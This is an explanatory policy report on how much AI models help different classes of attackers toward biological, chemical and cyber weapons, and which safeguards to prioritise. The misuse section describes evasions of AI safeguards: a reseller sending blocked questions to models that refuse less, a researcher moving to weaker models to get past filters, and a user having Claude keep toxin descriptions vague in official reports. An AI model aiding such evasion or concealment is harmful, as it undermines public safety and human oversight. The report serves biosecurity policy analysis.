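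Novices seem to have had trouble using what the models knew. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not tell. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for it to examine. However, the people who used AI most did no better on the only task with enough successes to check. Previous biology experience also made no detectable difference to how much AI helped on that task. This does not support the idea that people with a little training gain more than complete novices, but all the participants were close to beginners.

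Real attackers would face harder conditions than the trial's participants in some ways and easier ones in others. The trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. But participants worked only four hours a day, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. A determined attacker could continue for a year, and in Righetti's model most of the novices' successes come from that extra time.

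### Experts

Skilled insiders have less room to improve than novices, but the trials suggest that AI already gives them substantial help, at least with planning.

Anthropic tested how well biologists with doctorates could plan a difficult virology project, and published the results in April 2026 in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

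That model's successor, released in June, has two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of the safeguards. In one test in Anthropic's system card, six biologists with doctorates, three of them experts on plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using AI on a problem in crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease expert outperformed all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

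Anthropic considers this its strongest single piece of evidence that a model might replace rare expertise. But six pairs are too few to show that the specialists' advantage had disappeared. All six pairs used AI, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measured difference. A separate test on chemical weapons did have a comparison group, but it consisted of three chemists.

The testers also found serious weaknesses in Mythos 5, which favoured complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, presented its first plans too optimistically and made basic arithmetic errors. An expert would catch many of these mistakes that a novice would miss, which may explain why the chemistry testers with more prior knowledge got more from the model.

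Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new weapons and materially raise their chances of success. It judged that the model could not yet replace most world-class specialists, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. For known weapons, the company treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, though it says it cannot be fully confident either way. Anthropic went further in an August post about its biology safeguards, saying that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

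OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It did so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence". OpenAI applied the same label to the versions of GPT-5.6 it released in August 2026.

These classifications show that the companies can no longer rule out dangerous help, not that they have measured it. The companies also design most of the tests, choose the thresholds and judge the results themselves. They have, however, accepted real drawbacks because of these judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes safeguards that stop the general version from doing some legitimate biology work. Medical researchers must apply for access to the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing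 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has run a laboratory trial with experts. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who worked on the novice trial explains that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define for new research than for established procedures. The researcher recommends starting to design such trials now. Until someone runs one, the case that AI makes skilled insiders more dangerous depends on planning exercises and expert opinion, though it is still stronger than the case for novices.

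### Groups and states

Nobody has published a trial that resembles the work of a capable group such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had its own buildings and years to work. The closest substitute is another of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, in which five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an expert on operations and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in acquiring materials and in production. Reviewers looking for flaws found critical gaps in every plan. The uplift ratings are the teams' own impressions, but they suggest that AI helped least with the practical stages, where a group most needs help.

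There is hardly any public evidence on how much AI adds to states' capabilities. Governments do not publish tests of what AI could do for their secret programmes, and the volunteers in a company's tests are a poor model for a large military institute. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5 without its biological safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not believe states were making this a priority.

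### Who has tried

The most detailed public record of attempted misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. All five involved working scientists who hid their locations to use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. At least four had links to state institutions or state funding.

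In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the service to send sensitive questions to models that refused less often.

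In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave mainly clerical help. A customer of a different reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to cause disease.

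The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread between people. Both researchers described mostly medical aims. One told Claude to keep descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of intending harm, and says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity. The published facts support the narrower conclusion that scientists working for states want AI's help with research that could also serve a weapons programme.

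Even if the people AI helped in these cases had no intent to cause harm, scientists without such intent can still make a state more dangerous, because the intentions of a state's programme matter more than those of the individuals working in it. Anthropic points out that most researchers in the Soviet biological programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

The report's other cases show much clearer malice, and they involve conventional weapons and computer crime.

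| Class | Cases in Anthropic's report | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actors and loose criminal networks | A politically motivated hacker; suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment | Attacks on many victims, including the theft of more than a terabyte of data from one company |
| Capable groups | A Yemen-based cell developing guided rockets and missiles; a Russian freelance team developing a drone swarm | One apparently failed rocket test; drone software that the team tested in simulation |
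| States and their suppliers | A Russian espionage operation; three Chinese military research projects; a Russian buyer of restricted goods | More than 20 organisations targeted; software, technical proposals and intelligence reports |

The classes in the table are approximate. The Yemeni cell, for example, worked in the north of the country, most of which the Houthi movement governs, so it may have had more in common with a state programme than with a sect. The cell used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's filters blocked many but not all of its requests. In the four cases of weapons development, the actors already had relevant expertise and equipment, so AI saved them labour more than it gave them a new ability.

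AI seems to have made more difference to computer criminals. Anthropic reports that individuals with ordinary financial motives ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Its investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it. By OpenAI's measure, the models have also improved fastest at this kind of work. In September, OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

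Violent lone actors have used AI too. Police said that an American soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only information already on the internet. US investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs four months later had also asked an AI program about explosives. Each attack killed only the attacker. Terrorist organisations' best-documented use of AI is for propaganda. Supporters of Islamic State, for example, have used it to make videos that imitate television news.

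The two bombers clearly had violent intent, so it is not true that AI has helped only harmless people. It is less certain that AI made them more dangerous, because bombers managed without it for more than a century. On the public evidence, the most accurate of the four sceptical claims is that AI has so far helped ordinary attacks more than catastrophic ones. That is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for biology, because the skills used to steal data could also help someone build a destructive worm.

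### What the misuse reports leave out

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse, so they cannot show how common each class of attacker is. The closest thing to a representative sample is a 30-day search of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, which found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Chinese and Russian users dominate the weapons cases partly because the company was searching for users in forbidden countries. A scientist doing similar research for the American or British government could use Claude openly without breaking any rule about location.

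The biology cases include no novices, but some may have tried. Anthropic designed its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, and a clumsy request that the filters refuse at once would make a poor case study. A company also sees only what happens on its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any company, and police usually learn about a lone attacker's chatbot history only after an attack or an arrest.

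Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of the report's conclusions, including the need for controls on who may use its models. That is no reason to doubt the individual cases, but outsiders cannot check them because the company does not name the countries or institutions and withholds most of the scientific details.

### Replies to the sceptics

One objection to the reassuring studies is that they tested old models. RAND's study used models from the summer of 2023, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the 2025 laboratory trial. The objection is decisive against citing RAND's result, or the 2024 review, as evidence about AI today. The laboratory trial is also out of date, but the release of newer models does not by itself overturn its result.

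The o3 model, which participants in that trial could use, had already outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, about twice the experts' average, but novices who used such models did no better at the core tasks. Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on the same test. Since a model with twice the experts' score gave novices no clear benefit, one that scores 12 points higher might not either. However, newer models can do more of the thinking on their own, so a novice needs less skill to use them. Only another trial can show whether that is enough to help novices with the core tasks. METR proposes a trial every six months, and the first cost $1.9 million, which is little for a large AI company. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

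A second reply is that the absence of a catastrophic attack proves little, because such attacks would be rare even if AI had made them much more likely. Righetti estimates the annual risk from lone actors at 0.15 per cent without AI and 1.05 per cent with two thresholds crossed. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely, and then saw three years without an epidemic, should lower the probability of the second case only from 50 to about 49 per cent.

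This reply correctly rebuts an argument for safety, but it is not evidence of danger. It also applies much less to common crimes. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there is a huge sample of cyberattacks to study, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. If AI were helping computer criminals, the record of attacks should show it, and Anthropic's cases suggest that it does.

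The third reply is that nothing has happened because safeguards are working. Some direct evidence supports this, since Anthropic's filters restricted a researcher to its weakest models during weeks of work on a potential pandemic virus. But safeguards cannot explain why the novices in the laboratory trial did so badly, because the trial's researchers had switched the filters off. With the models of mid-2025, lack of practical skill was enough to stop most novices, whether or not a company refused to help them.

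Safeguards may matter more for Mythos 5 and its successors, which give experts more help. Safeguards are also easier to get around when some companies are stricter than others, as the platform that redirected its customers' questions showed. Counting the dangerous requests that filters block, grouped by the user's apparent skill, would test this reply more directly than the absence of attacks does.

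## The case for guarding against each class first

Filters on AI models would do little to restrain a state weapons programme, even if states posed most of the risk. The most dangerous class is therefore not always the best one to guard against first. The benefit of a safeguard is the expected harm from the class it targets, multiplied by the share of that harm it would prevent. Governments and companies have to weigh this benefit against the safeguard's cost.

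Righetti's figures for lone actors suggest that AI could change which group to guard against first. Without AI, novices account for about a quarter of the risk and biologists with doctorates for the rest, so stopping every attack by novices would avert only as much harm as stopping about a third of the biologists' attacks. If AI crosses two of Righetti's thresholds, stopping every attack by biologists would avert only as much harm as stopping about a quarter of the novices' attacks.

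### Novices first

The argument for starting with novices depends on three claims: AI improves their chances more than anyone else's, they far outnumber other attackers, and companies can stop them.

The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. They would still have to carry out those plans. A former official quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) said that AI gives people with "some limited experience" a better chance of succeeding at experiments, but the article also describes manual laboratory work as a barrier.

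The second claim is hard to dispute, and the number of capable novices may grow even without AI. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the cost and expertise needed for a biological weapon have been falling for nearly a century.

A novice probably needs advice from a model and materials from a supplier, and either can refuse. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, favours a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to verify their customers, record orders and check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed this kind of approach in June 2026. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that compulsory screening would be worth its cost even if only the United Kingdom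 required it.

The main objection is that novices would fail anyway. In the 2025 laboratory trial, nearly all of them failed, even though the researchers had switched off the models' biology filters. If that is still true, safeguards aimed at novices mostly prevent attacks that would have failed, and the effort would do more good against people who might succeed.

The reply is that safeguards against novices are insurance. In Righetti's AI scenario, the risk from novices rises more than twentyfold, so even a 5 per cent chance that AI has crossed the two thresholds would roughly double the expected risk from them. The safeguards also have to be ready before a model makes novices dangerous, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. This is a good reason to have such safeguards, but it doesn't show that they should get most of the money.

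The third claim is less secure than it looks. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that safeguards on leading American models are mostly voluntary, and that DNA screening is not required across the whole private market. Richard Moulange, an AI and biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, doubts that model safeguards will hold for long, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. The best commercial models now resist expert testers for hours instead of minutes. For open-weight models, the most promising protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Undoing this costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, but Moulange expects the cost to fall to thousands within two years. Companies may therefore be able to stop novices for only a few years, unless open models remain much weaker than commercial ones.

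### Critics of the focus on lone actors

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI companies and the institutions advising them concentrate too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". They are glad that companies take pandemics seriously, but object that states, terrorist groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person get much less attention.

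A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus reveals little about whether it can help with chemical weapons or explosives, because the technical steps differ. Hersman and Nelson therefore want separate tests for each kind of weapon. They also think smaller plots could give warning of larger ones, since a person exploring a chemical attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". A company that looks only for pandemic plots would miss this warning.

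Hersman and Nelson blame part of the problem on missing information. AI companies lack classified intelligence about which states and groups to worry about. Governments do not fully understand what the models can do and do not have the companies' records of suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances would study both kinds of information together.

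Hersman and Nelson's article identifies a gap in attention but does not estimate how the risk divides among the classes. The gap has also narrowed since they wrote in February 2026. In June, Anthropic published a test of whether its model helped with chemical weapons, and its September report was mostly about groups and people with links to states. Hersman and Nelson also want more work on "more probable" threats, many of which would kill far fewer people than a pandemic. Someone who counts only events with more than 10,000 deaths could accept their point about explosives and still prioritize pandemics.

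Mauroni agrees that the fear of lone actors is exaggerated, but doubts that the proposed partnerships will ever exist. Mauroni thinks an angry loner without a university education would probably fail to make a biological weapon even with an AI system that had no safeguards, and would find it much easier to buy a rifle. States with biological programmes can already manage with older weapons, and Mauroni challenges anyone worried about terrorist groups to name one that wants biological weapons today. Mauroni considers it practical, and much easier than regulating AI, to gather intelligence on the few states or groups that might attack and to act against them. Mauroni also recommends better laboratory security.

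This is a strong argument against putting unskilled loners first, but Mauroni explicitly assumes that the loner is not someone like Bruce Ivins. The argument therefore does not address skilled insiders, apart from the advice about laboratory security. Intelligence services can follow a known weapons programme or infiltrate a sect, but they may find no sign of a person who works alone and tells nobody.

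Arnold and Mauroni (2026) make a related complaint about American policy in *Possible Is Not Plausible*. They argue that hypothetical AI weapons have drawn attention away from what states are doing now, such as Russia's use of chemicals in Ukraine, while the government has lost expertise. Congress ended an annual report on countering weapons proliferation in 2013, the Defense Department closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a series of military conferences on the subject ended after 2023. They want officials to rely more on data about current weapons and how they are used. That would improve planning for the kinds of attacks that already happen, but it would not help much with an unprecedented catastrophe, because current trends contain almost no information about one.

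### Skilled insiders and capable groups first

Moulange thinks AI helps people and groups of middling ability most. He told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that complete novices may fail however much help they get, while the most advanced state programmes can already make dangerous weapons. A trained scientist or a moderately capable group is closer to the point where some extra help decides whether they succeed. He compares this with programming, where AI coding tools have helped software engineers more than people who have never written code.

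The reasoning follows from an S-shaped curve of success against skill. Suppose AI doubles everyone's odds of success. A chance of 1 per cent becomes 2 per cent, 40 per cent becomes 57 per cent, and 95 per cent becomes 97 per cent. The novice's chance doubles but rises by only one percentage point, compared with 17 points for the person in the middle. People who say that novices gain most are often thinking of proportions, while people who say that experts gain most are thinking of percentage points. Expected harm depends on the percentage-point gain multiplied by the number of attempts, so the gain alone does not show which group adds the most expected harm.

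By a rough calculation from Righetti's inputs, if AI doubled everyone's odds of completing the laboratory work and changed nothing else, biologists with doctorates would account for about two thirds of the additional successful attacks, despite making only one attempt in 50. Novices account for the larger share in Righetti's own AI scenario because it assumes that AI multiplies science graduates' odds by about twelve and biologists' by less than three, and that the number of attempts by novices doubles. The case for guarding against novices first therefore depends on AI helping them several times as much as it helps experts. The trials so far do not support that assumption, since experts have planned better with AI while novices have shown no clear benefit from it in the laboratory.

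Advocates of this priority also think that authorities can detect skilled attackers because they are relatively few. The strongest objection is that skill is very weak evidence of intent. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer notes, but biological attacks remain extremely rare. On Righetti's figures, the world's 150,000 or so suitably trained biologists together make one serious attempt about every 22 years. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each year would produce about 33,000 false alarms for each real attacker.

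Laboratories can partly address this problem by controlling access to dangerous materials. They can require two people to be present for sensitive work, keep an inventory and limit who may enter. These rules apply to everyone, so nobody has to predict who might be the next Ivins. But they work only inside laboratories that follow them, and a scientist who needed nothing from a restricted laboratory could avoid them.

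Capable groups are easier to detect than insiders because they have to recruit members, raise money and rent buildings, and any member may talk to the police. Both are close to succeeding, but intelligence work is much more promising against groups. Treating them as one priority therefore makes the argument for guarding against insiders first look stronger than it is.

### States first

States have the money and laboratories to do the most harm, and the measures that restrain them take the longest to build. Negotiating inspections, learning to trace an engineered disease and developing vaccines can all take years. Those who would guard against states first therefore argue that this work has to begin before the danger is obvious, even if another class poses a greater risk today. Much of it remains undone in the United States. National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons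 Deterrence* found that the country has no comprehensive strategy for deterring biological attacks.

Moulange finds AI's help to states deeply worrying, though he thinks skilled individuals and small groups have gained the most so far. North Korea has more room to improve than states with long-established programmes, since the US State Department's public assessments suggest it cannot yet do everything an advanced programme could. AI might help even Russia make something worse than any natural disease.

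Critics reply that states have the least reason to attack. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that states were unlikely to use biological weapons on a large scale in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, whereas non-state actors have repeatedly tried to use them. Too much attention to states has also had serious consequences before. According to an article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the CIA repeatedly warned senior officials in the spring and summer of 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, but they were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted the threat.

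That history is a good reason not to ignore other classes, but it does not show that governments can stop preparing for states. They have to maintain deterrence, especially if AI makes attacks harder to trace, and deterrence cannot prevent accidents. Governments can also start a slow measure first without giving it most of the money. For example, a government could begin a four-year vaccine programme and pass a DNA screening law in the same year.

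It is harder to say whether the long-term measures would work against a state that hides its role. DiEuliis and Giordano, in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, note that a government can conceal weapons work inside legitimate science and that investigators may struggle to trace an attack. Egel, Tarini and colleagues (2023), in *Can the United States Deter Threats from Uncertain Origins?*, studied three cases in which the source or nature of a threat was unclear, none of them biological. They concluded that only defences that reduce the effect of such threats were likely to work. They also thought the need to stay ambiguous probably limits how much an attacker can do. An epidemic might be an exception, because it could start with a few cases that look natural and then grow without further action by the attacker.

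### Blocking some attackers and deterring others

A report by the research organisation RAND, released in August 2026, does not pick one class to guard against first. ScholarPeer's October summary of the report, *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), describes six profiles of attacker, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology are nearly as advanced as America's. The central finding is a trade-off between blocking and deterrence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training. A state can mostly get round such obstacles, but it has more to lose, so governments have to deter it.

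The report proposes nine measures in four classes, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes as follows:

- managing access to information that could help an attacker, including some biological AI tools and datasets
- disrupting access to the materials needed for a weapon
- looking actively for signs of misuse
- deterring attacks, partly by preparing public-health services to contain an outbreak

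An attacker who gets past one measure may still meet another. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which leaves time to put these measures in place. But the hardest would take more than four years, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

A well-funded group with an apocalyptic ideology, such as Aum Shinrikyo, is the hardest case for this scheme. It has the money to overcome many obstacles, and threats may not deter it. ScholarPeer reports that ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt, but that well-funded groups mostly are not. Detection matters most against a group that is both, because the other layers are likely to be weak.

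RAND recommends pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, each of which may see only part of a pattern. In the example of the 150,000 biologists, suppose a second source also wrongly flags 1 per cent. If the two sources' errors are independent, both will flag only one innocent biologist in 10,000, and false alarms will fall from about 33,000 per attacker to about 330. In practice, the errors would overlap more, because a virologist who asks an AI model about viruses probably also orders viral DNA. Pooling should therefore work better for people with no professional reason to do both.

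RAND considered only disasters at least about ten times as large as Covid-19. Montague would expect a lone actor's attack on that scale with a new disease to fail even without safeguards. If so, blocking lone actors might save more lives by preventing smaller epidemics than by preventing the catastrophes that RAND designed its measures to stop.

### Which attackers company thresholds assume

AI companies set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and most of these thresholds assume a particular kind of attacker. Moulange said in January 2026 that the main biological threshold at many companies was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. OpenAI's "High" level fits this description. Anthropic assesses help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and separately assesses whether a model could help expert teams make new ones.

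*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a method that starts with scenarios. Evaluators imagine plausible routes to severe harm, ask which attackers might take them, and estimate the damage. They then choose tests for the abilities those attackers would need. This is closer to calculating expected harm than starting with one class of attacker is, but the result depends on which scenarios the evaluators think of.

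Moulange suspects that the industry focused on novices partly because they are the easiest people to test. Undergraduates are more numerous than experts and cheaper to recruit. The companies said that novices would benefit first because experts had less to learn. If Moulange is right about the S-shaped curve, a model could help experts a great deal before it crossed a threshold designed for novices.

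Expected harm justifies the focus on novices only if AI helps them far more than it helps experts. A better reason is that misuse by novices is easier to prevent. A company can refuse to guide a novice through dangerous work, but an expert needs less guidance and often asks the same questions as an honest scientist. A state can use its own models or try to steal one. Google DeepMind's approach therefore includes protecting its models from theft, which matters most against states and other sophisticated attackers.

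Some safeguards already reach beyond novices. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had withheld protein design and other research abilities from general users of its most capable model. A beginner would have little use for those abilities, so the restriction makes most sense as a precaution against experts. Such limits hinder medicine much more than limits on novices do, which is why companies prefer to restrict novices where they can.

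### Defences that work whoever attacks

Most measures suit one class of attacker, but vaccines and early detection reduce the harm from an epidemic whoever starts it.

| Measure | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on AI models | Novices | Do not cover open-weight models |
| Screening of DNA orders | Novices | Unlikely to stop states |
| Security inside laboratories | Skilled insiders | Depends on each laboratory's compliance |
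| Intelligence and infiltration | Capable groups | May miss a person who tells nobody |
| Tracing attacks and threatening retaliation | States | Cannot prevent accidents or deter people who expect to die |
| Vaccines and early detection | Every class, as well as natural outbreaks | Do not help against cyberattacks or conventional weapons |

Policymakers can choose a general defence without knowing which class dominates. A programme that cut deaths in every epidemic by 20 per cent would avert a fifth of the expected deaths, whatever each class's share. A measure that stopped 80 per cent of one class's attacks would match it only if that class caused at least a quarter of those deaths. Because estimates of states' share range from 15 to 80 per cent, few class-specific measures are sure to match the general programme.

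Kaelber (2026) favours this approach in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species, argues that AI tools can already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot design a wholly new one. Any defence should therefore centre on being able to stop pandemics of known viruses. Kaelber expects safeguards on leading AI models to help less in biology than in cybersecurity, because the most important tools for biological design are not chatbots.

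Some of these defences are already in development. Vaccines meant to protect against whole families of viruses, such as coronaviruses, have reached mid- and late-stage clinical trials, according to Wiblin. In Britain, a public-health programme analyses genetic material from samples to find emerging diseases. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that the programme was not designed to find AI-made viruses, but its method could help because scientists do not need to know exactly what they are looking for.

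Preparation may also discourage attacks, since a disease that doctors can quickly contain is a poor weapon. Guerra points out that this works only if governments publicly show what they can do, for example by responding quickly to natural outbreaks. According to Wiblin, Moulange favours vaccinating soldiers and essential workers in advance, so that an enemy would know society could keep functioning. Someone who wanted to kill everyone might attack anyway, but preparation would probably reduce the number of deaths.

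Junaid Nabi, a scientist at RAND's school of public policy whom Mauroni quotes, argues that American programmes for natural pandemics have crowded out defences against deliberate attacks. Disease surveillance designed for natural variants could miss an engineered disease, and investigators who trace a patient's contacts may not look for the person who caused the outbreak. This objection applies most strongly to programmes that prepare for a few familiar diseases, and less to vaccines for whole families of viruses or surveillance that can recognise an unexpected disease. DiEuliis and Giordano think defence is not enough by itself and want governments to disrupt weapons programmes directly.

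General defences exist for cyberattacks too. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to quickly find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. If defenders install a repair before attackers use the flaw, it protects against a teenager and a military hacking unit alike.
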